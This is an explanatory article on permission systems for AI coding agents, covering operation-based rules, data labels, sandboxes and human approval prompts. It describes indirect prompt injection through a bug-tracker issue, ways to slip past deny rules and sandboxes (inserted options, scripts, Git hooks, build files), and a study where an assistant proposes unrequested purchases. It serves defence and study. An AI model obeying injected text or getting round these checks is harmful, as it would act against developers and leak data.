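# Access control for AI coding agents: permissions based on operations and permissions based on data classification

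## Coding agents, permission checks and prompt injection

Access control for AI coding agents governs which actions an agent may take on a developer's machine and accounts. A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing and running tools to read and edit files, run commands and use the network. It normally has all the permissions of the person who started it. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, carries out each action and can block it.

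Designers can write rules for refusing an agent's actions in two broad ways. An operation-based permission depends on the kind of action, such as using a tool, running a command or pushing to a repository. A data-classification permission depends on how sensitive or trustworthy the data is. These categories are loose and unofficial, and most products mix them.

### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the failing date test described in issue 412, which an outsider wrote and posted to the project's bug tracker. The repository on the developer's machine is a folder of project files whose history the program Git records. It contains the source code, a confidential file called customers.csv, and a directory called .git/hooks. Git automatically runs the scripts in that directory at set moments, such as just before it records a change.

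The harness puts the developer's request and a description of the available tools into the model's context, which is the text from which the model produces its next output. That output may include a tool call, which is one proposed action with its arguments, here a request to read issue 412. The call is only text and has no effect until the harness executes it. The harness interprets the call, runs a permission check and, if the check allows it, executes the call. It then adds the result, in this case the words of the issue, to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model might next propose opening the test file, then an edit, then a test run whose error message leads to another edit. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call.

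Anthropic documents the same cycle for its own coding agent, Claude Code. The model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the phases of gathering context, taking action and verifying results blend together, so the agent alternates between reading outside material and making changes throughout a session.

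The permission check runs after the model proposes an action and before the action takes effect. In Claude Code, the check has three possible outcomes, according to *Module 1*, a third-party training lab on the agent loop. "Allow" runs the tool immediately, "ask" lets the user decide, and "deny" rejects the call and returns an error to the model. The error is added to the context like any other result, so the model may then propose another way to do the same thing.

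A permission check normally determines whether a subject may perform an operation on an object under given conditions, which Wei and Xiong (2026) call the classical question of access control in *Access Control for Agentic AI*. For a push, the Git operation that sends recorded changes to another copy of the repository, the subject is the developer's session and the object is a named branch (a line of changes) going to a named destination. These facts do not show where the idea for the push came from. This mattered less with older software, because programmers decided in advance which requests a program could make. An agent decides its workflow as it goes, based on the task and whatever it has read. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast with traditional systems.

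### Prompt injection

The model reads the text of issue 412 in the same context as the developer's request. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Kim and colleagues distinguish a direct form, in which the attacker controls part of the user's own input, from an indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in web pages, documents or other material that the agent later retrieves. An instruction hidden in an issue is indirect. Its author has no access to the agent and can only leave text where the agent is likely to look. The survey rates this position as the most constrained for an attacker but still highly realistic. Attackers have already used prompt injection to get into private repositories on GitHub.

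Instructions can also arrive in the names and descriptions of third-party tools. Some harmful material contains no instructions, such as a malicious software package that does its damage when the agent installs it. Kim and colleagues count this as a separate route of attack, and a defence that only checks text for suspicious commands would miss it.

Two runs of the agent on the date test can end in the same push for different reasons. In run A, the developer asks the agent to fix the test and push the branch to the project's public remote, a copy of the repository on a server that anyone can read. In run B, the developer asks only for the fix, but a passage in the issue contains the instruction to push, and the model follows it. In both runs, the agent reads the issue, repairs the test and ends with the same tool call and arguments. The branch contents are also the same, so the push exposes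 the same data. A check that receives only the subject, the operation and the object must therefore return the same result for both runs. This leaves open whether a check with more information could distinguish them.

Wei and Xiong classify prompt injection as an attack on the inputs of the reference monitor, the component that must approve every access. Engineers often treat it instead as a weakness of the model, to be reduced by better training. In Wei and Xiong's view, a document containing the words "also copy Bob" is data presented as authority, so the defence belongs in the authorisation layer. Their paper specifies such a layer but does not measure one in use, so it supports their classification more than their proposed defence. The classification does fit the two runs. A model that resists injection better will make run B rarer, but when run B does happen, the permission check will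 receive the same inputs as before.

### The confused deputy

A version of this problem existed long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX, where it also kept a file of statistics on which language features people used. To let it update that file, the engineers had given it a privilege called "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in its home directory.

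The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every component had followed its rules. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for a party who lacks that authority. Hardy says the confusion arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. The obvious patches fail. The compiler could refuse output names inside SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse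 only the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the list would need revision whenever a new one appeared. The engineers added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but then found that some applications needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen Boolean operators.

Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a resource and grant the right to use it in a specified way. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of a file name, so a user without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler write output there.

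In run B, the agent corresponds to the compiler, the outsider corresponds to the user who supplied the file name, and the developer's right to push corresponds to the compiler's licence. The compiler was easier to fix. Its code had one line for writing statistics and another for writing debugging output, so once the system let programs choose an authority, a programmer could attach the right one to each line. An agent has no such separate lines, because the developer's words and the outsider's words are in the same context and the model's next output depends on both.

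Ambient authority allows the confusion to do harm now, as it did in 1988. A program has ambient authority when it needs only to name an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the operation based on the standing rights of the account or program making the request. Programs on Unix and Windows ordinarily run with all the rights of the user who started them. When the agent runs `git push`, Git can use the developer's saved credentials, and nothing in the command records on whose behalf it runs.

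*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out two principles that affect how much harm can follow. Least privilege requires every program and user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For the date test, the agent needs the source code, the issue and a way to run tests, but not customers.csv or the hooks. It needs to push in run A but not in run B, so applying the principle exactly requires knowing what the developer asked for. Wei and Xiong point out that the privileges an agent needs also depend on a plan it has not yet chosen. An agent could draft a report from approved records on the local machine, or it could send the same records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan would still be excessive, because the agent could have drafted the report without disclosing the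 records.

Complete mediation is the requirement that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder add that this implies a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. A harness that checks each tool call can fail to meet both requirements. If the agent writes a script into .git/hooks, Git may run it later without a tool call requesting that it be run. In run B, the harness identifies the source of the push as the developer's session. The process does belong to that session, but the instruction to push came from elsewhere.

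### Two older traditions

Operation-based permissions descend from the access matrix. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes this matrix as a table with a row for each protection domain and a column for each object. A protection domain is a context in which a program runs, and later writers call it a subject. Each cell lists rights such as "read" and "write". When a program tries to read a file, the file-handling software looks up the cell for the program's domain and that file, and refuses if "read" is missing. In general, subject *s* may perform operation *r* on object *o* only if *r* is in *A*[*s*, *o*], where *A* is the table.

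The developer's row in such a table would hold "read" and "write" under the source code, customers.csv and .git/hooks, and "push" under the public remote. An agent that runs as the developer has every permission in that row. An operation-based permission for agents in effect removes "push" from the row or makes it conditional on asking the user.

The matrix is general because it leaves out what the information means. The drawback, as Landwehr (1981) notes in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, is that anyone with permission to read a file in such a system can typically copy its contents and distribute them in any way. Once the agent has legitimately read customers.csv, the matrix entry for that file no longer controls where the customers' names go.

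The other tradition, permissions based on data classification, began with paper military documents. These carry a sensitivity level, from unclassified to top secret, and sometimes a compartment for a subject such as nuclear weapons. A reader needs clearance for both, and the restrictions still apply after the reader has received the document. Saltzer and Schroeder called the equivalent in computers "putting strings on information", and gave the example of a tax adviser who may see a client's income but must not pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Data-classification permissions use labels, which record who may read the data (confidentiality) and whether its source is trusted (integrity).

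Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began to express the military scheme mathematically. Landwehr summarises the resulting model in two rules. "No read up" means that a user may not read information classified above their clearance. "No write down" means that nobody may lower the classification of information, and in practice it stops a program working at one level from writing to an object at a lower one. The second rule protects against hostile programs. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system from the late 1960s, labelled new files by the most sensitive material a job had opened, but a hostile program running for a cleared user could still copy secrets into an existing unclassified file. "No write down" forbids that copy whether or not the program is hostile, which makes it relevant to an agent that may be following a stranger's text. The rule also forbids many safe operations,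 and Landwehr reports that designers then had to choose between severe limits on what the system could do and heavy reliance on "trusted" processes exempt from the rule.

The two traditions were never wholly separate. Bell and LaPadula include an access matrix in their description of a system's state, alongside the classifications.

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning observed that most mechanisms control immediate access to an object but not where its contents can go afterwards. Denning's model gives every object a security class and specifies which classes of information may flow into which others. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can produce a forbidden flow. The classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class at or above both. This structure determines how to label anything derived from several inputs.

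An agent needs integrity controls as well as secrecy controls, because it should not follow instructions from an untrusted source such as issue 412. Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, built the corresponding model for integrity, in which levels express how far a subject or an object is trusted. Under Biba's strict policy, a subject may read only objects at or above its own integrity level and may modify only objects at or below it. The milder low-water-mark policy lets the subject read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted object it has read. After reading the outsider's issue, an agent could no longer alter the hooks, whatever instructions the issue contained. Biba conceded that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a subject can shut itself out of objects that its work requires. With the date test, for example,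 the agent has to read the issue to learn what is wrong, but it could not then repair the source code, which is presumably as trusted as the hooks.

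## Permissions that depend on the operation

A developer who wants the agent to repair the date test, but not to publish anything without asking, can set rules for operations. One rule lets the agent run the tests, another makes the harness ask before a `git push`, and a third blocks edits to `.git/hooks`. These rules apply regardless of what the files contain or what the model attempts. Anthropic explains that Claude Code itself enforces the rules, while instructions in a prompt or in the project's `CLAUDE.md` file affect only what the model tries to do.

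### Allow, ask and deny rules

A Claude Code rule consists of a tool's name and, optionally, a pattern that narrows it. The Bash tool runs shell commands, so `Bash(npm test *)` covers commands that begin with `npm test`, a common way to run a project's tests. Each rule assigns the calls it matches one of the three outcomes: allow, ask or deny.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. More specific rules get no priority, so a developer cannot forbid a group of commands and exempt one of them. For example, if a developer denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers all commands to Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule for the listing command `aws s3 ls` has no effect. The benefit is that nobody can cancel a prohibition by adding an allow rule to the user's, project's or organisation's settings.

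A repository can contain its own settings file. Claude Code applies that file's deny and ask rules immediately, but applies its allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them and asks whether to trust the folder. Otherwise a stranger could use a repository's settings to authorise actions on the machine of anyone who opened it.

The rules form part of a longer sequence, which Anthropic sets out for applications built on Claude Code:

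1. A hook, which is a program that the developer or organisation supplies, may block the call.
2. A matching deny rule blocks it.
3. A matching ask rule sends it for confirmation.
4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, may approve it.
5. A matching allow rule approves it.
6. The application decides any call that remains, for example by asking the user.

A hook can also return "allow", but Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules afterwards. Anthropic documents an exception for a kind of extension called a mod. On a machine without centrally managed settings or a team login, a mod the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule refused.

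Users also create rules when they answer prompts. If a user approves `npm test` and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the repository. Approval of file edits lasts only until the session ends. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same division in *Sema Code*, an open framework for building coding agents. Shell approvals last for the whole project, even though the researchers regard shell commands as potentially irreversible and edits as reversible within a session. A shell approval covers one command prefix rather than all edits, but it remains in force after the user's original task is finished.

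### Matching commands and paths

A shell command is a line of text in a small programming language, and one line can start several programs. Claude Code splits the line at separators such as `&&`, `;` and `|`. It runs the line without a prompt only if every part matches an allow rule or belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls` and `cat`. A deny or ask rule applies if it matches any part, even one nested inside a loop. Wang and colleagues write a similar allow condition as a formula. A command made of the parts *c*₁ to *c*ₙ passes the check if and only if

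head(*c*ᵢ) ∈ *W* for every *i* from 1 to *n*,

where head(*c*ᵢ) is the prefix with which part *i* begins and *W* is the set of approved prefixes.

This condition depends only on how each part begins, but the rest of the line can matter more. For example, `devbox run` runs another command inside a prepared environment, so an allow rule for `devbox run *` covers whatever follows, including a command that deletes files. Rules about web addresses are also fragile, because an address can redirect to a different site or come from a variable.

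Deny rules have the opposite weakness. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not match a push with an option between `git` and `push`. Anthropic says a deny or ask rule covers the form of the command that the model usually produces, and warns that the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". In run B, the outsider's text may influence how the model writes the command, so the developer cannot rely on the model using the usual form.

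When a requested path is a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), an allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match the rule, whereas a deny rule applies if either matches. A link inside the project therefore cannot be used to open a forbidden file elsewhere. But the harness can compare only the paths it finds in the call. A rule against reading customers.csv blocks Claude Code's file tools and `cat customers.csv`, but not a search of the whole directory that never names the file, or a Python script that opens the file itself.

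### Permission modes

A permission mode changes what happens to calls that no deny or ask rule has caught. Anthropic documents six.

| Mode | Effect on the remaining calls |
|---|---|
| default | Reads inside the working directory run. Edits and most shell commands need an allow rule or an approval. |
| acceptEdits | File edits in the working directory also run, as do commands such as `mkdir`, `mv` and `rm` there. |
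| plan | The agent explores and writes a plan. Edits to source files need approval even if an allow rule covers them. |
| dontAsk | Every call that would have caused a prompt fails. |
| bypassPermissions | Almost every call runs. |
| auto | A second model reviews actions such as shell commands and network requests. |

The effect of an allow list depends on the permission mode. If an application allows only the Read tool and selects bypassPermissions, the agent can still edit files and run shell commands, because the list determines which calls skip the prompt and this mode removes the prompts for the others. In dontAsk mode, the same list comes much closer to being a full limit on what the agent can do, although calls that never need approval, such as read-only shell commands, still run. Deny rules apply in both modes.

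If the developer has written no rule about pushing, the push at the end of the date test causes a prompt in default mode, fails in dontAsk mode and would normally run in bypassPermissions mode. These outcomes are the same in runs A and B.

### Codex and Gemini in Android Studio

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with a boundary that applies to all commands. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox mode, which limits what a command can do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project without asking, but it has no network access. It asks before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network. Codex therefore asks before pushing to the public remote, even without a rule for Git.

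Codex handles exceptions to that boundary with rules, which according to OpenAI's *Rules* control which commands may run outside the sandbox. Each rule's decision is "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden". If several rules match, the most restrictive decision applies, which gives the same result as Claude Code's order. Codex compares a rule with the command's arguments in order, starting from the first, so a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed change on GitHub, does not match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`. Codex splits simple chains of commands into parts, but if the line contains variables, wildcards or redirections, it treats the whole script as a single command. A rule can also include examples that should and should not match, which Codex checks when it loads the rule. These checks catch an error in the pattern only if one of the examples exposes it.

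Gemini in Android Studio, Google's assistant for building Android apps, requests permission for broader categories of action. Google's *Manage agent permissions* lists access to project files, external directories, web domains and sensitive data such as credentials, as well as shell commands and connections to outside tools. The user can choose "Allow", which applies once, or "Always allow". Permission for a high-level action, such as writing files, covers all related tools, and commands such as `ls` and `grep` run without a prompt if the agent already has read access. A separate setting runs shell commands in a sandbox.

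Users can understand these categories without learning a pattern language, but the categories are less precise. Permission to write project files, for example, covers both tests and build scripts. The separate entry for credentials depends on what the data is, so it also shows how products mix permissions based on operations with permissions based on data classification.

### Tool tiers

An organisation that runs many agents can assign each one to a tier with a fixed list of tools. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) defines five tiers. A "readonly" agent can read and search. A "scribe" can also write, but only within paths declared for it. The "operations" tier, for Git and deployment, and the "specialist" tier, for coding, add shell access. An "orchestrator" has unrestricted access to tools.

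Madatha's software rejects an agent's definition at installation if the definition requests a tool outside its tier. It checks a scribe's write by simplifying the path, rejecting any path that still contains ".." (the parent directory), and then confirming that the path begins with a permitted one.

Shell access adds the most power. Without a shell, the harness carries out every file access and can check each path against its list of writable paths. A shell lets the agent start programs that open files on their own, so the list no longer limits where the agent can write. An agent repairing the date test needs a shell tier to run it. A scribe could write the repair, but someone else would have to run the test.

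Tiers work only where the harness enforces them. Madatha reports that several of the products the software generates configurations for do little or nothing at run time to restrict an agent to its declared tools. Few projects seem to declare limits. In a sample of 10,008 public GitHub repositories, fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared permission boundaries, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflow files. Madatha calls this result fragile because the search program found only 31 genuine declarations.

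### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an operating-system boundary that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. The harness sets the limits before the command starts, and the operating system enforces them whenever the process tries to open a file or a connection. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, programs that Codex starts, such as Git, package managers and test runners, inherit the limits. The Python script that avoided a path rule by opening customers.csv itself would fail in a sandbox that blocks reads of that file.

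By default, Codex lets commands write only to the project and to temporary directories. It also makes the project's .git directory read-only, so a command in the sandbox cannot add a Git hook. Commits also write to this directory, so they have to run outside the sandbox.

Limits on reading have been weaker. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for its users, warned in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of its configuration. OpenAI has released permission profiles in beta. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on its community forum, says they replace the coarser sandbox modes. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets the agent write to the project, blocks access to files whose names end in .env, where developers often keep passwords, and allows connections only to listed domains.

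A permission rule determines whether a proposed command may start, and a sandbox limits what the process can reach while it runs. Neither can replace the other. A rule that allows `npm test` does not limit which files the tests open. A sandbox that permits connections to GitHub's domain cannot block pushes to a repository while allowing downloads from it, but a rule about `git push` can block pushes if it matches the command.

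Permission rules and sandboxing can also jointly determine when the agent prompts the user. When a Claude Code user turns on the sandbox, sandboxed shell commands run by default without a prompt, even if the user has a general ask rule for the Bash tool. A specific ask rule, such as one for `git push *`, still applies. Anthropic describes the sandbox boundary as a substitute for the general prompt. This reduces approval fatigue, the tendency to accept frequent prompts without reading them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar compromise for the company's own staff, a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

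These sandboxes are static, meaning their limits do not change according to what the agent has read. If the developer allows the agent to read customers.csv and connect to GitHub, the sandbox does not prevent it from reading the file and then sending the contents to GitHub.

### Eleven agents compared

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents as it stood in July 2026 and found three approaches to isolating commands on the developer's machine.

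| Isolation | Agents |
|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox supported by the product | Codex, Gemini CLI, Claude Code (the user must turn it on) |
| Containers or other environments that the user selects | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| None by default | Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw |

Codex has the most layers, with command rules, hooks, a model that can review approval requests, and a sandbox for each major operating system. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of about 100 lines, limits the number of steps and the cost of a run. Pi's tools run with all the user's permissions because, according to its documentation, a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Users can add isolation through extensions.

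Barbaste and colleagues conclude that sandboxing is a choice rather than a consequence of a program's size. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, yet neither has its own operating-system sandbox. An earlier edition of the study, which used a smaller sample, had suggested that larger programs were more likely to include one.

OpenCode relies on rules and permits most actions inside the project by default. It asks before the agent reads .env files or goes outside the project. When several rules match, the last one decides, so a later allow rule can reverse an earlier denial. Claude Code's rule order prevents this. OpenCode also parses each shell command and uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to decide how much of the command an "always allow" answer should cover. For example, always allowing one commit creates a rule for `git commit *`, not for every Git command.

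Hermes concentrates on dangerous commands. When it runs directly on the user's machine, it always blocks commands that match any of twelve patterns, even if the user has turned off approval prompts. The patterns cover commands that erase the whole file system or shut the computer down, among others. Hermes also undoes common ways of disguising commands, then compares the results with 47 more patterns.

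The study compares how the programs work and shows that developers disagree about where to put the boundary. It does not test the programs against attacks, so it does not show which design stops the most harm.

### What these permissions do well

Operation-based permissions don't require labels on data. A developer can open an unfamiliar repository and require approval for every push without first deciding which of its thousands of files are confidential.

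People can also find out what the harness would do by inspecting its rules before they run the agent. Claude Code's rules are text in settings files, which a team can review and record in Git. Codex has a command that takes a proposed shell command and prints the strictest decision and the rules that matched.

Rules about operations are especially useful for preventing destructive actions. Deleting a developer's home directory does harm even if every file in it is public and comes from a trusted source, so rules based on confidentiality and integrity labels would not block it. A deny rule for the deletion command applies whatever the files contain. Claude Code also has a built-in check for deletions of critical locations such as the home directory, and neither a hook nor an allow rule can approve a deletion that the check recognises. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss some commands.

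### When the operation does not determine the effect

All these rules depend on the name of an operation giving a good idea of what it will do. That is reasonable for `ls`, which lists files, but much less so for `npm test`, which runs whatever program the project has defined as its test. The agent may have just edited that program. A developer who allows both edits to the project and `npm test` has in effect allowed the agent to write and run any program, even though neither permission looks broad. Build commands have the same problem, as do package installations that run scripts from the package.

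Splitting command lines more carefully would not help, because the harmful action is in a file and the developer approved the exact command that starts it. A sandbox helps more, because it can stop the test program from contacting an unknown server or writing outside the project. But it still permits anything within its limits, so the test program could delete the project's source code.

A permitted file write can also cause harm after the agent has finished. The agent might change a build script inside the sandbox, where it has permission to write. When the developer later runs the build from an ordinary terminal outside the sandbox, the script runs with all of the developer's permissions. As with a script in .git/hooks, no tool call triggers it. Research published in July 2026 drew attention to this way of bypassing coding agents' sandboxes.

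Products protect some of the files that other programs trust. Codex makes .git and its own configuration directory read-only. Claude Code specially protects .git and .claude, and it asks before running a command that enters a different directory and then runs Git, because Git might execute hooks there. Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode removes the prompts for writes to protected paths. A fixed list also can't cover every trusted file, because some, such as build scripts, are ordinary project files that the agent may have good reason to edit.

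### Testing for unnecessary permissions

If names and patterns are poor guides to what an agent needs, a developer can withhold a permission and see whether the task still succeeds. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to repository instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which tell coding agents about a project's conventions. The paper calls these files "rules", but they are instructions to the model that a harness does not enforce. An attacker who can change one of these files might tell the agent to read credentials or upload project files.

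Aletheia first uses a language model to translate the instruction file's requests into separate permissions. An instruction to upload an archive becomes three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the destination. Aletheia then runs the agent on a task in a sandbox that grants all the requested permissions, plus the baseline that the task requires. For each requested permission, it restores the project to its original state and reruns the task in a sandbox without that permission. The instruction file stays the same, so the model still reads the request to upload. A file that requests *n* permissions needs *n* + 1 runs.

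A permission *p* counts as unnecessary when three conditions hold:

- the result passes the task's tests when the agent has every permission;
- the result also passes when the agent lacks *p*;
- the sandbox without *p* allows strictly less access than the full one.

The last condition excludes removals that change nothing, such as taking away permission to read one file when the agent may still read the whole directory. Aletheia flags an instruction file as suspicious if the file requests any unnecessary permission.

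In the evaluation, the agent had to rename a function in a Python program without changing its behaviour. Aletheia flagged all 314 instruction files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. On the harmless files, it took an average of 44.35 seconds and cost about $0.22 per file.

These figures come from one small task and one model, GPT-5.5. A harmless instruction to publish documentation would require network access that renaming a function does not, so the false-positive rate depends heavily on how much access the harmless files in the sample require. Shi and colleagues accept that an unnecessary permission does not prove malicious intent, and that removing permissions one at a time does not find the smallest sufficient set. An agent with two editing tools can lose either one and still do the task, but perhaps not both.

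The result also depends on what the tests check. Suppose an instruction file requires the agent to push after every repair. The tests for the date repair pass with or without the push, so Aletheia would flag the file. If the developer had asked for the push, as in run A, the tests would have to check that the branch reached the remote. Somebody must therefore write down what the developer wanted before Aletheia can determine whether a permission is excessive.

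Aletheia also cannot detect harm that uses only the access a task needs. Adding a hidden flaw to the Python program requires the same edit permission as renaming the function, so removing that permission would prevent both.

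## What human approval of an operation establishes

An ask rule leaves the decision to the user. Suppose the agent has repaired the date test and proposes `git push public fix-dates`, which would send its branch to the public remote. The harness displays the command and the developer answers yes. That answer could mean three different things:

- the developer consents to this exact call;
- the developer also consents to a class of later calls, such as all pushes;
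- the developer has judged that the call serves the task.

Many products have separate buttons for the two kinds of consent, often labelled "allow once" and "always allow". Neither button records a judgement about the task, and a prompt that shows only the command gives the developer little help to judge the task.

### What a prompt can show

The approval prompt is the same whether the developer asked for the push (run A) or the text of issue 412 caused it (run B). A developer who understands the command and approves it consents to that call. This approval does not establish that the push is part of the task, because the prompt shows neither the developer's request nor why the agent proposed the push.

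A developer in run B knows what they asked for, so they could compare the command with the request and refuse. But the harness receives the same approval whether the developer made that comparison or clicked without reading. Even an attentive developer might approve, since pushing a finished repair is a normal next step.

The command can also omit much of its effect. If the agent had earlier copied rows from customers.csv into the test data, the same push would publish customers' names. Of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved prompts that gave users too little information for an informed decision. Such prompts are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 15 production systems that ask for approval while the agent runs, and most of them ask about single commands or calls.

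Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the contents of an approval prompt matter. Eighty volunteers reviewed requests from an agent doing office work. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows the restriction and the file's history. Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs and made twelve decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

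| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

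A prompt that displays a full shell command is closest to the second row. The experiment may overstate how often developers would make the same mistake, because the volunteers in the first two groups never saw the restriction, whereas a developer can remember their own request. The benefit of organising the facts is also uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last design reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

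### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have called approval fatigue a core vulnerability of human approval.

The 93% figure does not by itself show that users are careless, because careful users would also approve 93% of the proposed actions if they wanted that many. A better test of carelessness would be how often users approve actions they should refuse, which Anthropic's figure does not measure.

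In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Among the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

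Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap between code review and approval exists because a reviewer can reread a finished change, while someone answering a prompt has to predict the effects of an action that has not happened. Respondents who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four of the types of action without careful checking, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

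Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the other respondents. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and quickly approving a familiar, low-risk command may be reasonable. Wu and colleagues also did not ask which actions respondents had already put on an allow list.

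Developers care whether an action fits the task. In the same survey, 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had requested. Only 34% mentioned an agent about to run a risky command. Since 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, much of this judgement may happen outside permission prompts.

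For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never grant administrator rights. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

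People cannot reliably refuse to share sensitive data when a prompt shows them a command, because the command may not name the files it opens. Someone who would refuse a request to read customers.csv may approve `npm test` without knowing that the tests open that file. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but an agent can bring confidential data into its context just by reading it.

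Growing trust could also explain why people approve more over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code written by agents, found that approvals rose while reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments on individual lines. Reviewers who had only become more confident in the agents might have approved more while inspecting just as closely. The decline in comments suggests that they also put in less effort, although some of that reduction may have been sensible. Comments on code are only an indirect guide to how people behave at permission prompts, which usually leave no comparable record.

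### Consent to later calls

"Always allow" reduces prompts, but the user consents to calls that the agent has not yet proposed. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent search a sales folder for prices and chooses "always allow". The permission applies to the search tool, so the agent can later search the user's entire home directory without asking.

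Their alternative, ConLeash, limits a standing approval to calls of similar scope. It describes each call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effects the call has. When users approve a call, they choose how far the approval extends, for example to one file or a whole folder. A later call with description *φ* runs without a prompt only if

*φ* ⊑ *φ*′

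for some approved description *φ*′, meaning that *φ* stays within *φ*′ on all four properties. A developer could use such a scheme to approve further pushes of one branch to one remote while still requiring a prompt for pushes elsewhere.

When Li and colleagues replayed 50 real agent sessions containing 1,435 calls, ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an approved scope. Approval for a whole tool sets no such boundary, so it gives no basis for flagging a call that uses the tool more widely. In a separate study, 16 participants granted standing permissions 3.5 times as often when they could limit the scope as when the permission covered the whole tool. This suggests that people find limited permissions easier to accept, but not that they choose the right limits.

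A harness could also try to infer standing consent from a user's previous answers. Salerno and colleagues advise against this because their interviewees sometimes approved requests out of habit or to meet a deadline. Anthropic saw a related mistake in Claude Code. The model that can approve actions in the user's place sometimes treated approval of a similar action as consent to the current one.

### An experiment with rules written in advance

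Users could avoid some hurried decisions by setting rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email, a trip to the airport and other errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested. The assistant proposed these seven on its own initiative, without any prompt injection.

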